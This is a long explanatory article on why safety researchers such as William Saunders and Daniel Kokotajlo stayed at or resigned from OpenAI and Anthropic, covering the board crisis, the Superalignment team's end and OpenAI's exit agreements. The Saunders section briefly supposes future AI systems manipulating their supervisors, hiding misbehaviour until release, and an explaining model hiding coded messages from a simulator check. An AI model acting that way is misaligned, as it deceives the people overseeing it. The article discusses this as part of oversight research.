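# Why safety researchers stayed at AI companies, and why they left, in their own words

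## Who left, when, and what a resignation statement can show

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their safety staff, who include policy and governance staff as well as engineers, study, measure, report or reduce the risks of the company's own AI. Since 2024, a number of them have resigned and publicly explained why. Several had believed for years that AI could lead to catastrophe, yet kept working for a company that builds it. Their accounts raise the question of why they stayed, and whether they left because the facts had changed or because they no longer found their reasons for staying convincing.

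Safety staff at AI companies do several kinds of work. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and some of its safety staff have studied how to control such a system before anyone has built one. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that this research also produced some of the most effective ways to stop today's chatbots from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons. Other safety staff test models before release, advise on policy, or tell the public what the tests found. David Robinson, who quit OpenAI in autumn 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

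Fear of the technology is common inside the labs, and senior people voice it openly. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new safety team, that AI far beyond human ability could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Many prominent researchers disagree. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who in 2024 considered the threat overhyped and AGI decades away. Working at a frontier lab is not puzzling for anyone who agrees with them.

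Those who share the fear but stay rely mainly on two arguments. The inside-influence argument is that a concerned person does more good inside the lab than outside it, because the company will build the models anyway and someone who worries about them should be there when it decides how to test and release them. The race argument, which is about the company rather than the person, is that a careful lab must keep building because less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and have long pitched their company as the more responsible one, as the Associated Press recalled in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Someone who rejects the race argument and thinks nobody should be building these systems can still accept the inside-influence argument as a reason to stay. Both arguments have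 some merit, but the inside-influence argument is hard to test, because a lab that behaves worse seems to need concerned people more, so bad news about the employer can count as a reason to stay.

Researchers also have more ordinary reasons to stay. The problems are interesting, and their colleagues are often friends. The labs pay partly in shares that vest, meaning employees come to own them over several years, so leaving early can cost a lot of money.

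### The departures

The table gives ten departures in the order in which people left.

| Person | Company | Job | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI | Alignment researcher, latterly on the Superalignment team | February 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Governance researcher | April 2024 |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | Head of alignment, co-lead of the Superalignment team | May 2024 |
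| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness | October 2024 |
| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Policy researcher who worked with Brundage | Late 2024 |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI | Safety researcher | November 2024, announced January 2025 |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Head of the Safeguards Research team | February 2026 |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Researcher | February 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI | Pretraining researcher | September 2026 |
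| David Robinson | OpenAI | Led transparency work on the safety team | Announced October 2026 |

The researchers left in different ways, which affects how much anyone can learn from their departures. Leike at first posted only "I resigned" (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*), and gave his reasons three days later. Brundage left after more than six years, as OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team (Obsolete, *End of an Era*). Adler's exit became news only in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported it. Sharma published a letter warning colleagues that "the world is in peril", but did not specify why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, 2026, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same week, Hitzig published an essay in the *New York Times* objecting specifically to OpenAI's advertising strategy. Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that AI labs should be run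 like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Unlike the others in the table, Coxon was not safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text, so his work went into making the systems more capable. He is included partly because his resignation thread directly addresses why people at these companies go on building AI if they believe it could kill everyone. At OpenAI, Coxon wrote, many "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he wrote, they have, but they believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore do it themselves. He is also included because Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, publicly confirmed some of his claims while remaining in their jobs. People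 who stay rarely say such things in public, and without these statements the record would come almost entirely from people who left.

### Two events at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit board that governed OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on the ground that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as OpenAI (2023) announced. By the end of the following Monday 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The company reached a deal in principle on 21 November, and Altman formally returned on the 29th, according to Metz's *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (2023). Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat; Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley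 lost theirs. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Kokotajlo, by contrast, came close to reading the episode as a fight over safety that the safety side lost. The new board had an interest in the firm's conclusions, and the public got only the summary. Still, Toner's testimony at a trial in May 2026 is broadly consistent with the firm's explanation of the dismissal: CBS News quoted her describing a "pattern of behavior" to do with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. A safety researcher could accept all of this and still conclude that nobody was now in a position to overrule the chief executive.

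The other shared event is the end of the Superalignment team. OpenAI created it on 5 July 2023, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to make AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent. Existing methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people cannot reliably judge work that is beyond them. The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the work on its successors. OpenAI set a goal of four years and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders announced their departures on 14 May 2024, and by 17 May the team no longer existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams and had begun doing so weeks earlier. Google and Meta had defended spreading out their own safety teams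 in the same way, while critics replied that a dedicated team is the surest way to get resources and a say in decisions. Either arrangement could work in principle, but OpenAI has since also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, in 2024, and later a seven-person mission alignment team, whose end Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed.

When Altman returned in November 2023, he told staff in a message OpenAI published that "we didn't lose a single employee". Within six months Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Sutskever had all left. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated to Goldman that of about 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained, so nearly half had left. He had left in April and was counting the summer's departures from outside, though he still had friends on the staff. His count also depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety,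 and it omits people who work on the safety of current models. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record, but did not give a different number. Goldman's article names ten of those who left, including the co-founder John Schulman, so many people did leave, but their reasons are much less clear. Kokotajlo spoke of "people sort of individually giving up", but he could not account for every resignation, and only a few of the people he counted have explained their reasons at any length.

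### Reading a resignation statement

People who resign tend to explain why they came and why they are going. Leike did both in May 2024. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the thread in which he wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place for the research. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his complaint on leaving that the company had put products ahead of safety. Neither remark explains why he stayed in the years between. A reason for staying is whatever a person says made it right or worthwhile to remain, and it may differ from their reason for joining. Someone might come for the research and stay because they have begun to suspect that their replacement would care less. Kokotajlo is unusually clear about the difference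 between joining and staying. He doesn't regret joining OpenAI and thinks he probably did some good there, but he regrets staying as long as he did, since he had started to think about leaving before the board crisis and "should have just done it".

Cognitive dissonance may explain why someone in that position might not just do it. It is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own conduct, and people are said to reduce it by changing a belief. Suppose you queue for two hours outside a restaurant and the food turns out to be ordinary. Wasting the evening clashes with your view of yourself as sensible. You can't get the evening back, but you can change your opinion of the food, and by the time you tell your friends about the meal, you think it was good. Adjusting beliefs or reasons so that a choice already made looks right is called self-justification. If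 you then queue again because you queued the first time, psychologists call it escalation of commitment.

A safety researcher who thinks the company is behaving recklessly but keeps working there faces the same kind of conflict between belief and action. She could resolve it by resigning, or by deciding that the danger is smaller than it seemed or that her own presence matters more. Kokotajlo suspected that something similar happens to whole companies. He told Goldman that they conclude it is good for humanity if they win the race to AGI because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized". Still, a researcher who says that her work inside a lab makes its models safer may be right, and having a motive to believe it doesn't show that she is wrong. Researchers who leave have also made a choice, often an expensive one, which gives them a strong motive to remember the company as worse, and their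 earlier reasons for staying as weaker, than they seemed at the time.

The date of a statement matters. A statement made while the person still worked at the lab cannot be influenced by a later decision to leave, but it can be distorted in other ways. The Superalignment announcement, in which Leike and Sutskever professed optimism, was also a recruiting advertisement. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and "express fear privately". Statements made after leaving are freer in some ways, but hindsight shapes them, and the person may have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. When Saunders announced his departure on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as William_S, one of the first people to reply asked why he had resigned and guessed that a confidentiality agreement was stopping him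 from saying.

Someone who read only Sutskever's resignation statement would not know that he had once accused Altman of lying. In 2023 he wrote the board a private memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Within days of Altman's dismissal, he had signed the letter asking for his return. When Sutskever left in May 2024, he praised the leadership, including Altman, and said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", in the statement Hetzner quoted. Two years later, testifying at the trial, he confirmed the memo and said he had signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed. He may have changed his mind between the memo and the farewell, or he may simply have been polite.

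## William Saunders: doubts over three years at OpenAI

William Saunders also meant to leave politely when he resigned on 15 February 2024, three months after the board crisis. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, an essay he wrote later that year, he explained that he had planned "to mostly go quietly" to avoid causing problems for colleagues who still thought it worth staying. The notice he posted in the spring as William_S listed his projects and gave no reasons for leaving, and Gizmodo's *William Saunders* reported that it was unclear why he had gone. From June he spoke often, to podcasters, journalists and the US Senate. Almost everything known about his doubts at OpenAI therefore comes from statements he made after leaving, most of them within about seven months.

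### What he worked on

Saunders had been a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and at Ought, a non-profit lab, according to *William Saunders*, his profile at METR, the AI testing organisation he later joined. He joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021. His projects there all addressed the problem of supervising AI systems, which the Superalignment team later took on. He told senators in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that future systems might manipulate their human supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release.

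Saunders first helped develop critiques, in which one language model points out mistakes in another's work for a person to see. His team published a paper on this in June 2022. In an undated comment on the Alignment Forum, probably from his OpenAI years, he sketched how to train a critic of proposed actions. People read the critic's objections to an action, and it earns a reward of 1 if they end up unhappy with the likely outcome and 0 otherwise. This also rewards persuasive attacks on good actions, so he thought developers would then need further rounds of evaluation, or debate. He called this a "hard but potentially tractable problem", as opposed to "100% doomed".

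Next he worked on a model's internal features, the patterns of activity that tend to appear when it processes a particular kind of text. There are far too many to examine by hand. Saunders refined an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method in which a language model writes an explanation of what a feature responds to. A "simulator" model then uses the explanation to predict when the feature will be active, so a bad explanation produces bad predictions. OpenAI published the work in May 2023. One worry was that the explaining model might hide coded messages in its explanations. Saunders suggested training the simulator to respond as a human reader would, because a human would ignore the code. He added that anyone who caught a model doing this should stop and work out what was going on.

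OpenAI then promoted him to manage a team of four, which studied features in context and built a tool called the Transformer Debugger. The company released it in March 2024, a month after he left.

In the essay, he says the goal of the research was to prepare in case OpenAI succeeded in building AGI and then went on to build systems smarter than most people. This is close to the inside-influence argument, although he never says it kept him at OpenAI. The research could only help if OpenAI was willing to use it, and to wait for it if it came late.

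Saunders's comment about critiques seems to be the closest he came to writing down a reason for staying while he was still employed, but it isn't very close, because he was discussing the research problem and didn't mention the company. Someone can think the problem is solvable and still doubt that their employer will wait for the solution, and Saunders ended up with roughly that view.

### Apollo or Titanic

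In July 2024 Saunders told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that during his three years at OpenAI he sometimes asked himself whether the company's path was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. He said OpenAI was on course to change the world, but when it released things "their priorities are more like a product company". He resigned because he "really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI". Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left* quotes the interview at some length.

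Saunders compared the Titanic and the Apollo program by how well the people in charge had prepared for things to go badly wrong, as they did in both. In remarks that Tangermann quotes in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*, he said the Titanic was reputed to be unsinkable but didn't have enough lifeboats for everyone, so a lot of people died. Apollo had enough redundancy that NASA could adapt after the failure on Apollo 13 and bring the crew home. One of his lifeboats for AI is that OpenAI could delay a new model while researchers worked out what harm it might do. The disasters he had in mind were a large-scale cyberattack or a biological weapon developed with a model's help.

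Only the essay describes the decisions that changed his answer. His doubts began with how OpenAI handled the models it already had, though he doesn't say when. He thought the leadership was going in the wrong direction, proposed ideas to people in power and felt ignored.

In late 2023, OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models and deciding what to do about them. The highest level of risk, "Critical", included models that could find and carry out attacks on all software, or create a new biological threat capable of killing millions. The first draft did not specify whether OpenAI would release a model it knew to be at that level. During the discussion, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. Saunders took this to mean that OpenAI might put the world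 at risk if it thought doing so was right, and says the question started him thinking about principles.

He and several others argued that the company should promise not to release models at the two highest risk levels unless it could reduce the risk. OpenAI made the promise, and he gives it some credit for that. He remained uneasy because the chief executive would still be the main judge of whether a model had become safe enough, and could override the internal advisory group. He also saw no serious attempt to avoid a race with other developers, though on reflection he gave partial credit for one unsuccessful alternative. During the November board crisis, he lost trust in the old board's ability to govern and in the good faith of OpenAI's leadership.

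The framework dispute is good evidence for the inside-influence argument, because several employees objected to a policy and the company changed it. But Saunders also reports that many or all of the people who spoke up have since left, so anyone who has to defend that promise later will probably do it without them. His reply seems to be that a promise is worth little when one man can decide that its conditions have been met. OpenAI already had a powerful chief executive in 2021, but its board could, on paper, dismiss him. By February 2024 Saunders had watched that board try and fail, so on this point at least he had learned something new.

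### Asking more than once

"Would sometimes ask" means that Saunders asked himself the question repeatedly, but he doesn't say how he answered it in 2021 or 2022. Asking repeatedly may have been sensible, because nobody can learn from one rushed launch how a company will behave around dangerous models, and if researchers quit at their first doubt, the labs would soon employ only people who had none. But asking can also be a way to put off a decision, because it feels conscientious and nothing has to change as long as the answer is "hard to say". Saunders doesn't mention deciding beforehand how much like the Titanic OpenAI would have to look before he left.

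Parts of the essay read like an attempt to repair that. He says that while at OpenAI he sometimes dreamed about having been a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He thinks he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, and he likes to think he would then have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get one. One of the essay's eight principles is that anyone in a race should write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop. Another is to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles. The warning signs include being kept in the dark, being isolated from power, and seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, and he thinks "the safest default option is to just leave". He also writes that people who have worked hard to build something and make it safe "can't be trusted to really think critically about the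 possible downside risks". Those people plainly include safety researchers, and presumably Saunders himself.

He began to think about these principles during the framework debate, so at most a few months passed between his first having the beginnings of a rule and acting on it. The earlier delay, when he had doubts but no rule, remains hard to explain. It is undated, and may have lasted a few months or most of his time at OpenAI.

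In the essay, Saunders also sets a test for the race argument. He defines racing as taking an action that would be bad for everyone else and justifying it by saying that it makes you more likely to win, and that your winning would be better for the world than a rival's. He doesn't reject this argument outright, but he asks anyone who relies on it to check how close the rivals are, to weigh how much worse their victory would be against the risks of racing, and to seriously try alternatives, including diplomacy. He thinks some Western labs would be more responsible than others if they won, but he isn't sure by how much, and the difference could change.

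### Different audiences, different reasons

Saunders explained his resignation somewhat differently to different audiences. In June 2024, the notes to the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety* attributed it to "systemic issues" at OpenAI. In July he told Kantrowitz's listeners that the company had the priorities of a product company. Later that summer he spoke to Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, who reported in *Scoop* that Saunders had left because he lost faith that OpenAI would honour its safety commitments.

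Saunders told the Senate in September that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". The words "by themselves" make his complaint about an employer a case for regulation, and he chose evidence to support that case. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around the access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. In answers that Hendrix published in *Transcript* (2024), Saunders said that the company was reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed its researchers down, and that it often told customers when a product would ship and only then worked out how much safety testing to do.

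At the end of the hearing he gave a more personal reason. He had thought there was at least a 10% chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, though he added that it would probably take longer. Many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. He had not felt comfortable working for an organisation that wouldn't do as much as possible to prepare for that possibility.

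Saunders told senators about stolen models and fellow researchers about an executive's alarming question, as suited each audience. His accounts are consistent, but they contain two separate complaints. One is that OpenAI was careless and might not keep its word. The other is that no company, however careful, should make such decisions alone. The first principle of his essay *Principles for the AGI Race* is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority available for a dangerous decision, so even the most scrupulous lab would violate it by deciding in private. Saunders applied the same standard to Anthropic, which he criticised for getting a proposed oversight body removed from SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. A reader who replied to the essay on LessWrong wanted to agree with the first principle but wasn't sure, and suspected that anyone able to raise the money for a frontier lab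 would be the wrong sort of person to aspire to such rules.

Saunders's second complaint, that OpenAI meant to build AGI without asking the public, was as true when he joined as when he left. It can explain his resignation only if he had recently come to care about it, and his account of the framework debate suggests that he had.

Some of the events he cites also came too late to have influenced his decision to leave. He learned about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreement when he resigned, and says that it "broke my trust completely and confirmed my fears". The Superalignment team, which closed three months after he left, had leaders who struggled to get the resources they needed, according to his testimony to senators. These events help explain why he gave up on leaving quietly, and may also have affected how he remembers the years before.

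### Is the comparison fair?

Saunders told Marcus that current AI was not all that scary. So the launches that reminded him of the Titanic involved products he didn't consider very dangerous, and he was using them to judge how OpenAI would behave when it had something worse. That is reasonable, since commercial pressure is unlikely to ease as the products become more valuable. But it isn't conclusive, because a company that is casual about a chatbot can still be strict about a model that could help make a weapon. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI at least promised to be stricter with more dangerous models. At the hearing, Saunders himself favoured rules that become stricter once tests find a dangerous ability.

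The Titanic analogy is unfair to OpenAI in some ways. Because everyone knows that the ship sank, the comparison suggests that OpenAI was headed for disaster, though the outcome wasn't yet known. OpenAI also never claimed that its technology couldn't cause a disaster. Its leaders had warned publicly that it might lead to human extinction, and Saunders told senators that the company had "pioneered aspects" of the testing for dangerous abilities.

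Apollo was also less careful than the comparison implies. Tangermann reports that when Business Insider pointed out the programme's own safety failings, Saunders replied that nobody can develop a new technology with "zero risk" and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps". The worst failing was a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, too, and President Kennedy announced its deadline before anyone knew how to meet it. Two of Saunders's criticisms of OpenAI are that it is racing and that it fixes the date first. A better contrast with OpenAI is what NASA did after the fire, when it flew no crews for more than a year and a half.

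The Titanic suits Saunders's argument better than he may have realised. It carried more lifeboats than British law required, so a company could follow every rule and still not have lifeboat seats for most of its passengers. Saunders wrote in 2024 that, as far as he knew, no law would stop a company from releasing a model at the Critical level. The Titanic's passengers, unlike the astronauts, also hadn't knowingly accepted the danger.

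In the essay he sets a more exact standard by ranking the kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it impossible for AI. Precise theory of the sort physicists have comes next, followed by an argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, backed by tests. He ranks it much lower when developers find that a model can do something dangerous and patch only that behaviour. He considers this "unacceptably perilous" where catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand the fault can't know how many similar ones remain. He puts "vibes" last. People can use this scale to argue about where a particular release belongs, which is hard to do with a comparison to two famous voyages.

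OpenAI seems never to have answered Saunders directly. The nearest thing to a reply at the hearing came when Senator Josh Hawley read out what Altman had told the same subcommittee in 2023, that OpenAI conducts "extensive testing" and brings in external experts before releasing any new system. Hawley asked Toner, the former director, whether that was accurate. She thought it could be an accurate description of the company's activities, and that the real questions were how much is enough and who decides. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive forecasts of its own progress were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. So Altman's description could be true and Saunders could still have been right to leave, given how soon he thought the danger might come. Saunders expected the company to say it was improving, but told senators he doubted it would "be ready in time".

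At the end of the essay he says he plans to help build expertise in government or civil society "instead of just joining another lab and hoping for the best". He then worked at METR, which now lists him as a former staff member. He doesn't appear to have said more publicly about his reasons in 2025 or 2026.

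## Daniel Kokotajlo: hope that OpenAI would become more careful, and its loss

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, two months after Saunders. His job there was to forecast AI progress. He writes on his forum profile that he gave up a philosophy PhD to work at two research organisations, AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI progress. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in September 2025, recalled that it got a good deal right, including the rise of chatbots and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him as a governance researcher in 2022.

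In a statement to Vox, which The Decoder reprinted, Kokotajlo said he had joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that the company would "rise to the occasion" and behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. He and many colleagues slowly came to think that this wouldn't happen. He lost trust in the leadership and quit. The hope was a reason for joining, but if losing it made him leave, it was presumably also a large part of why he stayed.

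### Staying on a prediction

A researcher who expected OpenAI to slow down for AGI could admit every fault in its current conduct and still have a reason to work there. Moving fast at that stage did not show that the company would fail to slow down later, just as a driver who speeds on an empty motorway may still slow down when he reaches a town.

The hope had some basis. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) notes that OpenAI had said it was willing to slow down, miss out on profits and allow outside oversight. In 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. Sutskever and Leike, who both cared about safety, held senior posts. People also tend to take a danger more seriously as it comes closer. But investors and rivals also take AGI more seriously as it comes closer, so OpenAI would probably face the most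 pressure to hurry when it most needed to wait.

Only the arrival of AGI could settle whether OpenAI would be careful with it, and by then a disappointed researcher could do little. Anyone relying on such a prediction needs earlier evidence. If OpenAI meant to be careful with AGI, it should have tested each stronger model for longer and been more willing to delay its release. But a failure to do so is never conclusive, because the prediction has no date. GPT-4 wasn't AGI, and the next model might not be either.

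Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have given a date or a probability for his hope that OpenAI would become more careful, though he gave them for many other things. In June 2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

His forecasts of AI progress also affected how long he could wait for OpenAI to change. In an earlier job he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, which would give a careless company decades to become more careful, but if AGI is three years away, the company should already be changing. So Kokotajlo could have lost confidence in OpenAI because he came to think it had less time, even if it hadn't become any worse. He told 80,000 Hours that his timelines shortened gradually as he followed the field for more than a decade, so this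 probably doesn't explain why he left in April 2024 and not a year earlier.

### How the hope failed

The most specific incident Kokotajlo has described is a test of a new version of Bing, which Microsoft quietly began in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The two companies had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

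Microsoft disputed this when the Times report appeared. Its spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Kokotajlo's account is second-hand. If it is right, one of the companies skipped a procedure meant for this very situation and faced no consequences. That would give some reason to doubt that OpenAI would follow a stricter procedure later, with more money at stake. Kokotajlo thought safety procedures in general rarely slowed anything down.

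He resigned more than a year after that first release, so if he knew about the Indian test at the time, it didn't end his hope. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against the risks instead of charging ahead with better models. He says Altman claimed to agree, but not much changed.

Agreement from the chief executive might keep a hope like Kokotajlo's alive, since it suggests that change is coming and that anyone who leaves now will miss it. OpenAI also did some of what he was asking for that year. In July it announced the Superalignment team and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, and by the end of the year it had drafted the Preparedness Framework, which Saunders and others managed to strengthen. A researcher could have seen these steps as signs of growing care. But according to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later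 reported that the Superalignment team got only about 1% to 2% of the computing power.

Kokotajlo told Fortune that his concerns about OpenAI's changing culture had begun before the board crisis, and that the crisis "sort of sealed" things. His hope had depended on someone being able to make the company slow down when the time came, and the directors he regarded as focused on AGI safety had just lost their seats. He still stayed for another five months.

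He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. This matters more for a governance researcher like him than for an engineer. Someone who studies how the world should prepare for AGI can do a fair amount of good inside a lab that lets him publish the results. Otherwise he has to rely on persuading his managers, and Kokotajlo had already tried that with the most senior of them.

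All this fits his description of a gradual loss of trust. Each episode made the prediction less likely without refuting it, and he hasn't pointed to anything in the spring of 2024 that forced his decision to leave. The lack of a single trigger also makes his case easy to belittle. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned readers not to expect jaw-dropping allegations, since the Bing test was his only specific complaint in the Times report and Microsoft denied it. That describes the report fairly, but someone who thinks a company will behave badly in three years doesn't need a scandal today to justify leaving. Confidentiality terms that Kokotajlo had accepted on joining also limited what he could reveal, so outsiders have to take much of his judgement on trust.

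OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, didn't address the details in her reply. She defended the company's safety record and said that employees had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. The company had announced a new safety and security committee the week before. A hotline helps when managers don't know about a concern, but Kokotajlo had already told the chief executive what he thought.

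### What he wrote before he left

An email Kokotajlo sent his team in April 2024 seems to be the only public record of what he thought of OpenAI's conduct while he still worked there. He said he was leaving because he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave ..." once its systems come close to matching people. He thought neither the world nor the company was ready, and he worried that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions".

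The email supports Kokotajlo's later account on the main point. In it, he was already complaining about how OpenAI *will* behave, so he didn't invent the failed prediction for reporters. He gives the same reason in one line on his forum profile. But he had decided to leave by the time he wrote the email, and it doesn't show how strong his hope was in 2022 or whether he had noticed it weakening in 2023. A written version of his plea to Altman would be better evidence, though we have only what he said about it afterwards.

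When he wrote about rationalising, he used "we", including himself in the accusation that his colleagues were finding good reasons for what they were going to do anyway. By June he was calling OpenAI "they", telling the Times that "they are recklessly racing to be the first there". The change of pronoun is natural, since he had left. The harsher tone may partly reflect the two months between, when the Superalignment team closed and OpenAI's treatment of departing staff became a public row, largely because of him.

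### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI staff often get most of their pay as equity. Because the company is private, they can't sell this equity on a stock market and have to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell. Once the equity has vested, employees tend to regard it as their own, like salary they have already been paid.

Vox obtained OpenAI documents and published many of them on 22 May 2024. In April 2023, Altman had signed papers for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under their terms, anyone who left had to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, so a new employee who noticed the clause had no particular reason to worry about it.

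The document people received when they left was much broader. Piper, who saw it, reported on 17 May that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. In return, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned, and anyone who signed and later broke the agreement could lose that equity too.

OpenAI also gave people little time to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told by email that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One man refused and found a lawyer, and OpenAI then sent him new papers saying that without his signature he couldn't take part in future tender offers. OpenAI could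 then truthfully say that it hadn't taken his units, even though he couldn't do anything with them.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to give up the money as a result. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work might reimburse him. Kokotajlo wrote there that he was still bound by confidentiality obligations he had signed when he joined, but had taken on no new ones when he left. He wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

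He guessed in the same thread that the equity would have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. When a reader asked how he had calculated this, he clarified that the total included the equity, so a family left with $15 would have given up $85. The Times put the equity's value at roughly $1.7 million, by his account, and TIME put it at about $2 million. If the 85% and the $1.7 million are both right, the family had about $300,000 besides. He could have resigned and kept all the equity if he had signed the agreement, but he gave it up to be free to talk about his resignation.

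OpenAI's position changed several times in a week:

- **17 May.** After Piper's first report appeared, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy as they had understood it. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied: "This statement reflects reality."
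- **18 May.** Altman apologised. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that he hadn't known about it and should have, and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.
- **22 May.** Altman and other executives answered staff questions about the contract at a meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Vox published its documents the same day, and OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the wording only now.
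- **23 May.** OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was releasing a majority of them from the promise not to criticise it.

According to a company statement quoted by Quartz, the release didn't apply where the non-disparagement promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Vox noted that OpenAI also hadn't committed to letting critics sell their units. The company said only that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change.

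It is hard to believe that nobody senior knew. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Altman's position is somewhat better, since chief executives do sign long corporate documents without reading every clause. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked whether his signature on the documents contradicted what he had said.

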